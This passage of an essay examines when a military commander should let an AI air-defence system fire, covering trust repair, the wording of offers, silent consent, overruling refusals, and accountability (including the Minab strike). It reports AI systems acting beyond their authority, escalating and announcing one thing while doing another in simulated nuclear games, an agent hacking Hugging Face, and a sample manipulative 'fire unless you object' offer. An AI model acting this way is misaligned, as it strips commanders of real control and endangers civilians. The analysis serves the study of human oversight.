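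When the guide blamed the sensor, its benevolence rating recovered fully and its integrity rating almost fully, but its benevolence rating fell further when it admitted to a choice. The students reacted similarly to the robot and the human.

They were being reasonable, since they had just learned that the guide would put them in danger to save time. But the result gives people who run such systems an incentive to describe deliberate monitoring as a technical fault. If an engineer tells the commander that a wrong setting gave the system access to the messages, the commander should ask for the records of who changed the setting and when.

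### Apologies and denials

In *Towards Ethical AI*, Beau Schelble and colleagues tested whether an AI teammate could regain trust after behaving unethically. Each of the 40 teams had two people and an autonomous teammate, which acted ethically or unethically on each of three missions and then apologised or denied wrongdoing. People trusted both the teammate and the whole team less when the teammate acted unethically. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored that trust.

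*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which trust in the AI teammate had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. That level was measured after the first mission, when the unethical teammate had already misbehaved once, so it may be well below where trust started.

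Denials may fail partly because they make the problem look permanent. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) asked people to read about an AI teammate that had broken trust. Participants thought the cause was more likely to last if the AI denied wrongdoing than if it apologised, and if the breach was one of integrity rather than competence. A follow-up with live teams had too few participants to be conclusive.

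Apologies and explanations cannot always fully restore trust, even after ordinary mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made errors. After three errors, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in their eyes.

In *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, 14 US Air Force pilots compared themselves to parents of a developing machine. They said they might forgive unethical behaviour while the machine was still learning, but would expect better once it had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and see that it was improving, though they doubted they could follow a machine's reasoning.

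*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) examines repairing trust by changing the agent's authority. The commander could do something similar by cutting off the system's access to messages. Unlike an apology, this would prevent another breach, and her technicians could check that it had worked.

### What soldiers and workers accept

Preventing a breach is probably easier than repairing trust, and research on workplace monitoring suggests how. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes towards employers whose monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance. Monitoring of any kind was also associated with more stress, a serious drawback in a system meant to keep a crew fit for duty.

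People often object more to what their employer might do with a sensor's results than to the sensor itself. Construction workers resisted location tracking because it could reveal idle time, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*. Truck drivers, who value the privacy of their cabs, strongly resisted cameras there.

Military personnel have more to lose. A U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that sailors and Marines may fear being punished over their sleep data, and raises the question of what should happen to the service record of someone whose data regularly keeps them from flying. Midwood cites evidence that military pilots may avoid medical care for fear of losing their flying status. A pilot with that fear might also take off a sensor when expecting to sleep badly, or stop mentioning tiredness in messages, so the monitoring would miss the pilots who most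 need to be identified.

Midwood proposes deciding in advance what the data is for, who can see it, how long it is kept and whether it can affect a pilot's flying status, with independent oversight. This should make pilots more willing to accept monitoring, though nobody has tested the effect in the proposed system. Researchers studying soldiers have mostly examined whether devices are accurate, comfortable and acceptable to wear. Bovens and colleagues found only 19 articles that dealt adequately with the ethics of monitoring soldiers' health. Eight of those reported original research, but the reviewers still found a lack of empirical studies focused specifically on the ethics.

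This research supports the claim that secret monitoring damages attitudes towards the organisation responsible. None of it measured whether monitored people trust an AI system less with a weapon, so it doesn't show how far the damage extends to attitudes towards the system's other work.

### Whether a breach should count against delegation

There is a good case for ignoring the privacy breach when the aircraft appears. The exercises measured how well this system identifies aircraft, and reading messages did not make it worse at that. In *Towards Ethical AI*, teams with an unethical teammate scored no lower than the others. Refusing to delegate would also hurt the people on the base whose messages the system read. In tested conditions, keeping the veto causes more deaths than it prevents, and the extra deaths are among these people.

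Anger may also distort the commander's judgement. The students in Kox's study rated the guide's integrity lower immediately after the explosion, before they knew whether it had made a mistake or acted deliberately. A commander who generalises from one kind of failure to another could similarly conclude that a system that reads private messages is bad at reading radar.

The commander would be relying on the system to identify aircraft and to stay within its orders, for example by firing only near the base and stopping when she tells it to. Exercises that score only correct identifications reveal little about whether it will obey those orders, and she can't check this in forty seconds. If the system has opened messages after someone told it not to, she has direct evidence that it may not stay within its limits.

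The earlier table leaves out another reason to worry about concealment. If headquarters hid the reading from her, it may also have hidden poor test results, and she didn't run the tests that produced the 4% false-alarm rate. An authorised breach is weaker evidence against the system, but it could cast doubt on every figure the same people gave her.

The breach should therefore matter to the extent that the same controls or people govern the decision to fire. A disregarded instruction should affect her decision a great deal, while a wrong setting in messaging software unconnected to the missiles should barely affect it.

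She learned about the messages a day before the aircraft appeared, so she had time to find out which of these had happened. Her engineers could have checked the access records and asked headquarters whether anyone had authorised the reading. They could also have run an exercise to see whether the system held fire when her orders forbade a shot it would otherwise take. If nobody did any of this, the chance that the system oversteps is still 57% when the aircraft appears, and she should keep her veto if she thinks a system that oversteps would fire at more than one airliner in seven.

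## When the AI offers to act on its own

An offer to act is an AI's proposal to take an action itself. In the commander's case, it is a short message on her screen, and she has forty seconds to answer.

### What the offer should contain

The message should give the action, its scope, the system's confidence, the deadline, and what the system will do if nobody answers. A badly designed system might send this instead:

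> High-confidence threat detected. I can neutralise it now and keep your crew safe. I will proceed in 15 seconds unless you object.

The offer uses the word "neutralise", so the commander has to work out that it means firing a missile. It doesn't limit the action to one aircraft. "High confidence" could mean 85% or 99%, and the offer doesn't mention that the aircraft might be an airliner. The system will fire if she doesn't reply by the deadline, which is shorter than the forty seconds she actually has and takes away the time she needs to check the radio and the flight schedule.

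The line about keeping her crew safe gives her no information, but it may make her more likely to agree. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a study in which signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests, while signs of its integrity predicted it less well. A commander who reacts the same way might let a caring tone outweigh what she learned about the private messages.

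A better offer would be:

> I request permission to fire one missile at track 12 and no other target. Test results suggest a 98% chance that it is an attacker, but nobody tested me under this jamming. If it isn't, it may be an airliner. I need an answer within 40 seconds. Without one, I will hold fire, as ordered. If I fire, you can abort until impact.

At four words a second, she can read this in about 12 seconds. She needs another 20 seconds for her checks and 5 to decide, which leaves 3 seconds to spare. If the system read it aloud at an ordinary speaking pace, the reading would take about 18 seconds and she would run out of time.

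The warning about jamming is worth the seconds it takes to read, because without it she couldn't tell whether the system was working in tested conditions. If she checks the aircraft herself and concludes that it is an airliner, the chance that it is an attacker is still 92% in tested conditions, on the earlier figures, so she should let the system fire. In untested conditions the chance is 71%, below the 83% needed to justify firing, so she should refuse.

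### What makes acceptance valid

A commander's acceptance of an AI's offer to act on its own is valid only if she has the authority to give it, understands what she is accepting, has real alternatives, sets limits, and can take it back. If she approves an action without understanding it, she has not really authorized it, just as a patient who signs a form without knowing what the surgeon will do has not really consented.

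Authority is the easiest of these to settle in advance. If the commander's orders reserve the decision to shoot at a possible airliner for headquarters, her approval does not authorize the shot, even if the system prompted her for it. The system also has to verify that she is the one answering, and not a junior officer at her console.

The commander spends most of the forty seconds on understanding, but she can do some of that work earlier. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* recommends briefings before medical exercises that explain the AI's role, scope and known limitations. If she already knows what "98%" means and which conditions the testers covered, she only has to absorb the facts about this aircraft.

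A commander has no real alternative to accepting the AI's offer if refusing it means leaving her crew to die. She might be able to fire the missile herself, send the crew to shelters, or call the aircraft on another frequency. Nobody can devise and organise such options in forty seconds, so her staff have to prepare them in advance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its AI models to behave, offers a useful way to set limits. It requires the user and the AI to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which goals the AI may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The scope also includes a time limit, after which the AI stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the AI hands work to other agents, the same limits apply to them. In one example, an assistant booking a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and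 a deadline of 24 hours. An equivalent scope for a commander would be limited to one missile, one aircraft and forty seconds.

Once the commander accepts the AI's offer, she can withdraw permission only during the 20 seconds before her missile reaches its target, and only if the missile has a working self-destruct command.

Forty seconds can therefore be enough for the commander to validly accept the system's offer, but only if she and her staff have already settled nearly everything except the identity of the aircraft. If they haven't, she can still say yes, but she will be guessing at what she has allowed the system to do.

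### Acting within the commander's intent

Armies already let subordinates act without asking permission for each step. Under mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and leaves the method to the people carrying it out. US Army doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command. Under that doctrine, subordinates should also use their initiative when an order no longer fits the situation, as long as they serve the commander's intent.

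The commander could give her system an intent too, such as protecting the base without endangering airliners. That would save time, because the system wouldn't have to ask about every aircraft. The difficulty comes when something happens that her orders don't cover.

OpenAI's rules for AI agents treat that situation in almost the opposite way. The company revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the examples. A user has authorised the AI to pay a supplier's regular invoices of up to $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the AI must stop, because the change may indicate fraud. The AI also may not exceed agreed limits, even to benefit the user.

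A change in circumstances can give a subordinate more freedom under mission command, but under OpenAI's rules it can end the AI's permission to act. In Just Security's example of the drone swarm, a human lieutenant who found that the tanks had scattered might reasonably pursue them one by one, while an AI following OpenAI's rules would stop and ask.

The stricter rule makes sense for a new system. A lieutenant has trained with the commander, knows much of what she left unsaid, and can face a court martial for misjudging it. A machine may guess her intent correctly most of the time, but she has no record of how well it guesses in situations her orders don't cover. Exercises could provide that record, and she could then gradually give the machine more freedom, as she would with a new officer. However, while stopping to ask does little harm when the question is about an invoice, it can be as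 deadly as acting when an aircraft is forty seconds away.

### Reasons to accept and reasons for caution

The case for accepting is that fewer people are likely to die, at least in tested conditions. The commander has no time for a longer investigation. If she refused because she would feel more comfortable deciding herself, she would be putting her comfort ahead of other people's lives.

An offer can also be evidence that the system's test results apply, if the system can recognise familiar conditions and offers to act alone only in those. But a system that doesn't detect the jamming will make the same offer with the same confidence, so the commander needs to have tested separately how well it recognises familiar conditions.

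Whoever writes the offer chooses which options the commander sees, and may leave out the best one. Suppose she could hold fire and send her crew to shelters, which would reduce the deaths from an attack from 20 to 5. Firing would then be the better choice only if the chance that the aircraft is an attacker exceeded 95%, instead of 83%. When the system identifies an attacker in untested conditions, that chance is 92%, so firing would lead to 8.3 deaths on average and sheltering to 4.6. An offer that left out sheltering would wrongly lead her to fire, even if all its numbers were accurate.

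A commander who agrees to one shot may also find that the system, or the officers who configure it, treat her answer as a precedent for the next aircraft. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had intended. Narrow permissions that expire help prevent this, but the system then has to ask more often. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. A commander who approves thirty harmless requests a day, such as requests to turn a radar dish, may approve the next one without reading it.

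Finally, the offer can make a refusal harder to defend afterwards. If the commander refuses and the aircraft attacks, the log will show that the system offered to stop it, whereas if she accepts and the passengers die, she can point to the system's confidence. She may therefore feel safer accepting, even if she thinks an attack is too unlikely to justify firing. Warning her only about deaths among her crew would add to that pressure, so a fairer message would also mention the passengers.

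### Whether silence can count as consent

Management by exception may save lives during a raid, but that doesn't settle whether the commander's silence gives the system permission to fire.

Philosophers have discussed silent consent mainly in relation to governments, whose citizens rarely consent explicitly. A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a change to the next board meeting and asks whether anyone objects. Silence can count as agreement there because the people present know that he is asking for their consent, have a reasonable time to object, know how to do so, and won't suffer greatly if they do. The commander's silence might mean that she agrees, but it could also mean that she never saw the message, is still checking the radio, or is unconscious.

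A similar rule appears in UT Austin lecture slides on authorising AI agents, where a sample program includes a warning never to treat "operator unavailable" as implied permission.

During a raid, that rule could cost lives, because the system would hold fire on attackers whenever the commander failed to answer.

The commander can avoid most of this conflict by giving an order in advance. Before the raid, she could authorise the system to fire if she doesn't answer within forty seconds, provided that the aircraft meets certain conditions and the radar is free of jamming. The permission would then come from an order she had hours to consider, and her silence would only trigger it. In the bad offer, the system announced that silence would mean yes, though nobody had given it the authority to make that rule.

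### Whether the AI may act after a refusal

The hardest case is when a system predicts deaths and offers to prevent them, but the commander clearly refuses. Her own figures provide an argument for letting the system fire anyway. When she and the system disagree in tested conditions, about 18 people die on average if it obeys her and about 8 if it overrules her.

But those figures hold only if she and the system have judged the same aircraft on their usual evidence. She may have refused because the airport has just called to report a lost airliner. The system can't determine how much weight to give her refusal without the reason, and she has no time to explain. Overruling her is also worse in untested conditions, causing about 29 deaths compared with 14 from obeying her, and the system may not detect that conditions have changed.

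If a system ignored a commander's refusals, she could no longer safely give it any other permission. Even letting it track an aircraft or prepare a missile would risk it deciding to fire. If she is convinced it should overrule her in familiar conditions, she can order that in advance and give up her veto there, but the system shouldn't make that decision for her.

People admire some soldiers who departed from procedure. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an alert of incoming American missiles as a false alarm, and he was right. But Petrov held back from escalation, so his example would support a machine that declined an order to fire on an airliner, not one that fired after its commander had refused permission.

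The system may warn her again if it receives new information, for example that the aircraft has released a weapon. Repeating the same warning more urgently would only add pressure, as Holbrook's robot did.

### When people let a machine take charge

People can also hand over authority when the AI hasn't offered to take it. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) had 25 people with no first aid training treat a mannequin pumping fake blood from a shoulder wound. ChatGPT played the emergency operator and guided them through the treatment.

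Trained evaluators scored the treatment from 1 to 5. Twenty of the 25 participants scored 2 or less, because they left out at least one essential step, such as keeping firm pressure on the wound. Yet their trust in the AI averaged 18.6 out of 25, compared with 18 for the five who did well.

ChatGPT gave an order in 74% of its turns, and no participant ever gave it one. Some of its instructions were incomplete. For example, it told only 72% of participants to keep applying pressure. In one session, a participant reported that the bleeding wasn't slowing and that the victim showed signs of shock. ChatGPT told her that emergency services were on the way, asked her to call back if anything changed, and ended the call.

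The researchers had told ChatGPT to be authoritative and always ask a follow-up question, which must explain some of the participants' passivity. The participants also had no way of knowing how well they were doing. The sessions took place in early 2024, and current models would probably give better instructions, but that alone would not teach people to notice bad ones.

*AI is Here to Stay*, a discussion of AI in leading roles, argues that followers actively grant leadership. If so, these participants granted it simply by answering questions. The commander could do the same if her system asked her to confirm the track, then the speed, then the lack of a radio reply. After three quick confirmations, she might approve the last step of an attack she had never decided on. Grace and colleagues suggest that, when there is time, an AI should sometimes ask whether the person wants it to take the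 lead. The commander would then at least have a chance to refuse before gradually losing control.

Kroon, at Delft University of Technology, studied an agent that took authority first and offered to give some up afterwards. Thirty people each led two robots, RescueBot and HelperBot, through a simulated search for injured victims. The participant controlled HelperBot, but after about four minutes RescueBot, without asking the participant, ordered HelperBot to assist it.

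RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also reduced its own autonomy by recommending actions instead of announcing them, and it offered a button that stopped it from calling on HelperBot.

| Average trust score | Before the breach | After the breach | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66 | 60 | 59 |
| Promise and reduced autonomy | 64 | 62 | 55 |

Trust fell over the course of the mission, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, the study could detect only a large effect. It had no group without a promise, so it can't rule out that the promise prevented a bigger fall. The simulation also slowed down badly towards the end, which probably reduced trust in the robots. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of the breach and given them more to do.

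Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to restrict RescueBot, and five of the nine had lifted the restriction by the end. People used the extra control even though their trust didn't recover. A limit on the system's authority can protect the commander's crew whether or not it restores her trust in the system. The limit also doesn't depend on her noticing each breach. One participant wrote that the robots had acted entirely on their leader's decisions, apparently unaware that RescueBot had not.

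### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Whether the commander should accept an offer also depends on how AI models behave when the stakes are high. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

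Payne ran a longer test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, and lost to both other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a commander whose system behaves cautiously in exercises without time pressure should test it again with a forty-second limit.

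Eight of the 30 options involved making a concession, and no model ever chose any of them, even when losing. At most, the models sometimes reduced the violence.

In Payne's experiment, the models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in more serious confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. The models were addressing an enemy in a game where bluffing could help them, so the experiment doesn't show that they would mislead someone on their own side. But if a system did treat its own commander this way, the commander couldn't judge its honesty about missiles from its honesty about small requests.

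Recognising a weakness did not make the models correct it, which is more worrying for the design of offers. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A warning in an offer is therefore not evidence that the system has allowed for the problem. A warning such as "Nobody tested this jamming" is still useful to the commander because she can act on it herself.

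Newer models have since replaced all three, and none of the three was designed for air defence. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how any current system would behave.

### How far to believe a stated confidence

The confidence a system states when it offers to act is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into an assistant, and much less closely afterwards. The mismatch was far larger in the Air Force's experimental targeting program.

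Even a modest gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy can be deadly near the commander's threshold for firing. Suppose the system reports 90% confidence that each of 100 aircraft is an attacker, but only 80 are. Every report exceeds the 83% she needs to fire, but accepting every offer would save 1,600 people on the ground and kill 2,000 passengers.

The right probability also depends on how common attackers are. In tested conditions, if 70% of such aircraft are hostile, one that the system identifies as an attacker has a 98% chance of being one. If only 1% are hostile, the chance is 19%. A system that kept using wartime assumptions after a ceasefire would be far too confident, even though its radar worked as well as before. She should therefore ask how often the system has been right when it reported 90%, and what share of aircraft it assumed were hostile when it calculated that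 figure.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on when their models may act on their own judgement. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's October revision made faithfulness to human intent, rather than blind obedience to the letter of an instruction, the foundation of its approach and added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

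A model that tries to infer what people really want could use its inference to justify overruling them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a passage that rules this out by allowing the model to help users reconsider, but not to treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. On thezvi's reading, the AI should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. If the commander refused, her system could report its estimate of 20 deaths but could not fire.

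In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models not to reinterpret their highest-level rules even if a message claimed that thousands of people would otherwise die. Anyone can write such a message. Similarly, an enemy who could feed the commander's system a false radar track could make it predict deaths that were never going to happen. The document also barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality.

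The rules allow an AI to stop on its own initiative in some cases. Clubic reports that an agent must stop its work and alert people if it discovers that tests of AI models are running without supervision.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is similar on this point, although thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid drastic action on its own initiative, and to raise concerns or decline to continue instead. Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or that it predicts they would prohibit if asked. OpenAI's rules don't allow a model to do anything more because it predicts that someone would approve.

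These rules suit work in which stopping is usually safe. At an air-defence base, stopping can let an attacker through, so someone has to decide in advance what the safe default is. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a model built for a weapon might follow other rules.

Models also don't always follow the rules they have. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidelines. CNA notes that the update followed growing scrutiny after one of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A commander who wants to keep the final decision would be safer with a launch circuit that physically can't fire until she closes it.

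## Who answers for a delegated decision, and what should not be delegated

If a commander lets an autonomous system fire and it shoots down an airliner, the passengers' families will want to know who is responsible. Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible, and that armies should therefore not use such systems.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a responsibility gap. His argument has three steps:

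1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can fully predict or control a machine that keeps changing its behaviour as it learns.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed enemy soldiers who had clearly shown that they wanted to surrender. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the system might choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer didn't choose the target and couldn't have foreseen the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow also held that an army may fight only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, so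 he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

The usual reply is that a commander answers for the decision to delegate. People can know how risky something is without predicting each outcome. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a park can't know whom it will bite, but we still blame them when it bites. The commander knows that, in tested conditions, her system fires at about four airliners in a hundred. If she lets it act alone, she accepts that risk and has to be able to explain why.

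In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects armed forces to write rules that make commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already hold them responsible when ships run aground. She points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies that part more safely, but the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft.

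A commander may have to answer for a death without being to blame for it. If she studied the test results, set sensible limits and was unlucky, she owes the families an explanation but may have done nothing wrong. If she ignored a warning about jamming, she is to blame. Sparrow could object that the families in the first case have nobody to blame, but neither do the families of patients who die in well-performed surgery. Human control does not guarantee that anyone will be punished either. People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, yet none of them faced a court martial. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

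When a system fails in conditions nobody has tested, whoever chose to use it there is still to blame for that earlier decision, because they knew, or should have known, that its error rate was a guess. This is true even though the responsibility gap looks widest in such conditions, where nobody can tell the commander what risk she is accepting.

However, the reply can put the blame on the wrong person. Suppose headquarters configured the system and hid its poor test results from the commander. Investigators may find it convenient to blame only her, because she pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for delegating only if she could see the evidence and was free to refuse.

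### What the law asks of a commander

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Lawyers call this "command responsibility", and it is narrower than answering for one's decisions.

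This rule assumes human subordinates. A machine can't commit a crime, because it can't have a criminal intention, so there is no crime that its commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would instead have to treat the system as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it, and prove that she meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, that she was reckless about it. An honest mistake about a radar track usually meets neither standard. A merely careless commander might therefore escape conviction for a war crime, though she could still face military discipline and her country could owe compensation.

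The law of war also governs the attack itself. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these duties in detail. Its main rules on precaution apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people, but the Protocol doesn't say how close to the attack they must make their judgement.

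Distinction is the easiest of the three duties to automate, at least for aircraft. A machine may be better than a person at telling whether track 12 is a bomber or an airliner, because that is a question of fact. Telling whether a man on the ground is surrendering is much harder. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. The commander's threshold of 83% came from counting deaths, and a court would not have to accept it.

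Proportionality means comparing the civilian harm an attack may cause with the military advantage it should bring. No sensor can measure how much harm is too much, but a commander can make some of these judgements beforehand. She might decide that stopping an attacker justifies dropping wreckage on empty desert but not on the town next to the base, and the system could then apply her decision using a map. Her reasons are likely to still hold if the system acts within forty seconds, but they could easily stop applying while a drone searches for targets for six hours.

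Precautions include checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A machine can do part of this, for example by aborting the missile if the aircraft turns on a civilian transponder. It can't act on a phone call from the airport unless someone passes the message to it.

The duties require that a person's judgement still fits the facts when the weapon strikes, though none clearly requires a person to approve every shot at the last moment. That fit is harder to ensure the longer the system operates alone and the more its surroundings change. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly warns that it is difficult to predict and limit what autonomous weapons do, which makes it harder to comply with the law.

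### What is known about AI and the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab shows how responsibility can become unclear even when people make the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

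Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that in March 2026 former military officials blamed the strike on people rather than AI, because people had fed out-of-date information into the Maven targeting system. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance, according to Military Times, but the published accounts don't show what part the model played in ranking the school.

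The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) later reported a larger role for the software, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The site had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven received the site with its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day of the war. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from those units reviewed the site.

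The officials said some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the data that goes into the software or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence the software caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, some personnel thought Maven was doing a check that Palantir had never promised.

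Unlike the gap Matthias described, this one doesn't depend on a machine that learns to act in ways nobody could foresee. Someone could have closed it by writing down who had to check the age of the intelligence on each target. The commander likewise needs to settle which checks are hers and which are the system's. If she assumes the system has checked the flight schedule, and its designers assumed she would, nobody will have checked it.

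The officials spoke anonymously, and readers can't compare their account with the full report. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A United Nations fact-finding mission has already reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. Its report is not binding, but it places the duty to verify on the state that attacked, whatever software its staff used.

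### Whether an approval button shows control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

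A log showing that a commander approved a shot after 35 seconds proves only that she pressed the button. Investigators would also need to know what was on her screen, what else she was doing, and whether she had ever refused such a request. Exercises can provide better evidence. Instructors can include simulated airliners among the targets the system asks her to approve. If she stops nine out of ten, her approval is a real check, but if she approves them all, it only adds her name to the report.

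Mysyshyn wanted systems to be tested under realistic time pressure, and to check whether operators can interrupt them. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards, since statistical AI can respond very differently to slightly different inputs. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties say whether AI was involved. The law doesn't specifically require that, so even Congress may be unable to tell how often an approved strike began with an AI error.

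An approval button can also make the person pressing it feel less responsible. In the mid-2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer". Someone who clicks on symbols may feel far removed from the people they represent, and may come to see the decision as the computer's. Each approval may then feel like a formality, even though it is recorded as a human decision.

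*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also describes a moral buffer around autonomous weapons. But it notes that drone pilots, who may work on a different continent from their targets, still suffer emotional distress, possibly because they watch people die in high definition. This suggests that what a screen shows matters more than the target's distance. The commander sees only a symbol labelled "track 12". Displaying how many people would be on board if the track were an airliner would weaken the buffer.

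### Whether some killing decisions must stay human

Many people would object to letting a system decide whom to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than the commander and she accepted full responsibility. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that using autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings.

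One version of this objection is that killing someone without any human having considered whether they should die violates their dignity, because it treats them as an object. Another version is about the reasons for killing. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Even if he shoots only lawful targets, it seems wrong to send him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons either.

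An obvious reply is that an artillery shell has no reasons, and few people think this makes artillery wrong. The reasons belong to whoever fires it. A commander who tells her system to shoot down attackers does so for a good reason, to protect the people on the base. As for dignity, the airline passengers would probably care more about their chance of being shot down than about whether a human or a machine had considered their case.

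Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner chooses where the shell goes, while a drone sent to attack anyone who matches a profile may kill a man no person has ever thought about. This is a serious objection to machines that pick out individual people. It is much weaker against the commander's system, because she is considering this particular aircraft when she accepts the offer. The ICRC's position reflects a similar distinction. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and only to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

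The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case on the other side. He argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves and don't act out of fear or anger. He also says they could avoid the human tendency to distort new information to fit expectations, which he gives as one reason for the Vincennes disaster. Arkin thinks we have a duty to use machines if they would kill fewer civilians, but he has supported a moratorium until they meet that standard.

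By the commander's figures, requiring her approval in tested conditions raises expected deaths from 1.9 to 3.48. That is a large increase, but it falls entirely on the base, where expected deaths rise from 0.7 to 3.36, while those among passengers fall from 1.2 to 0.12. Someone could reasonably prefer the veto because soldiers have accepted risks that passengers haven't. Pointing to the lower total without the veto, as the argument from accuracy does, doesn't refute that view, because the disagreement is about how much weight each group's deaths should get.

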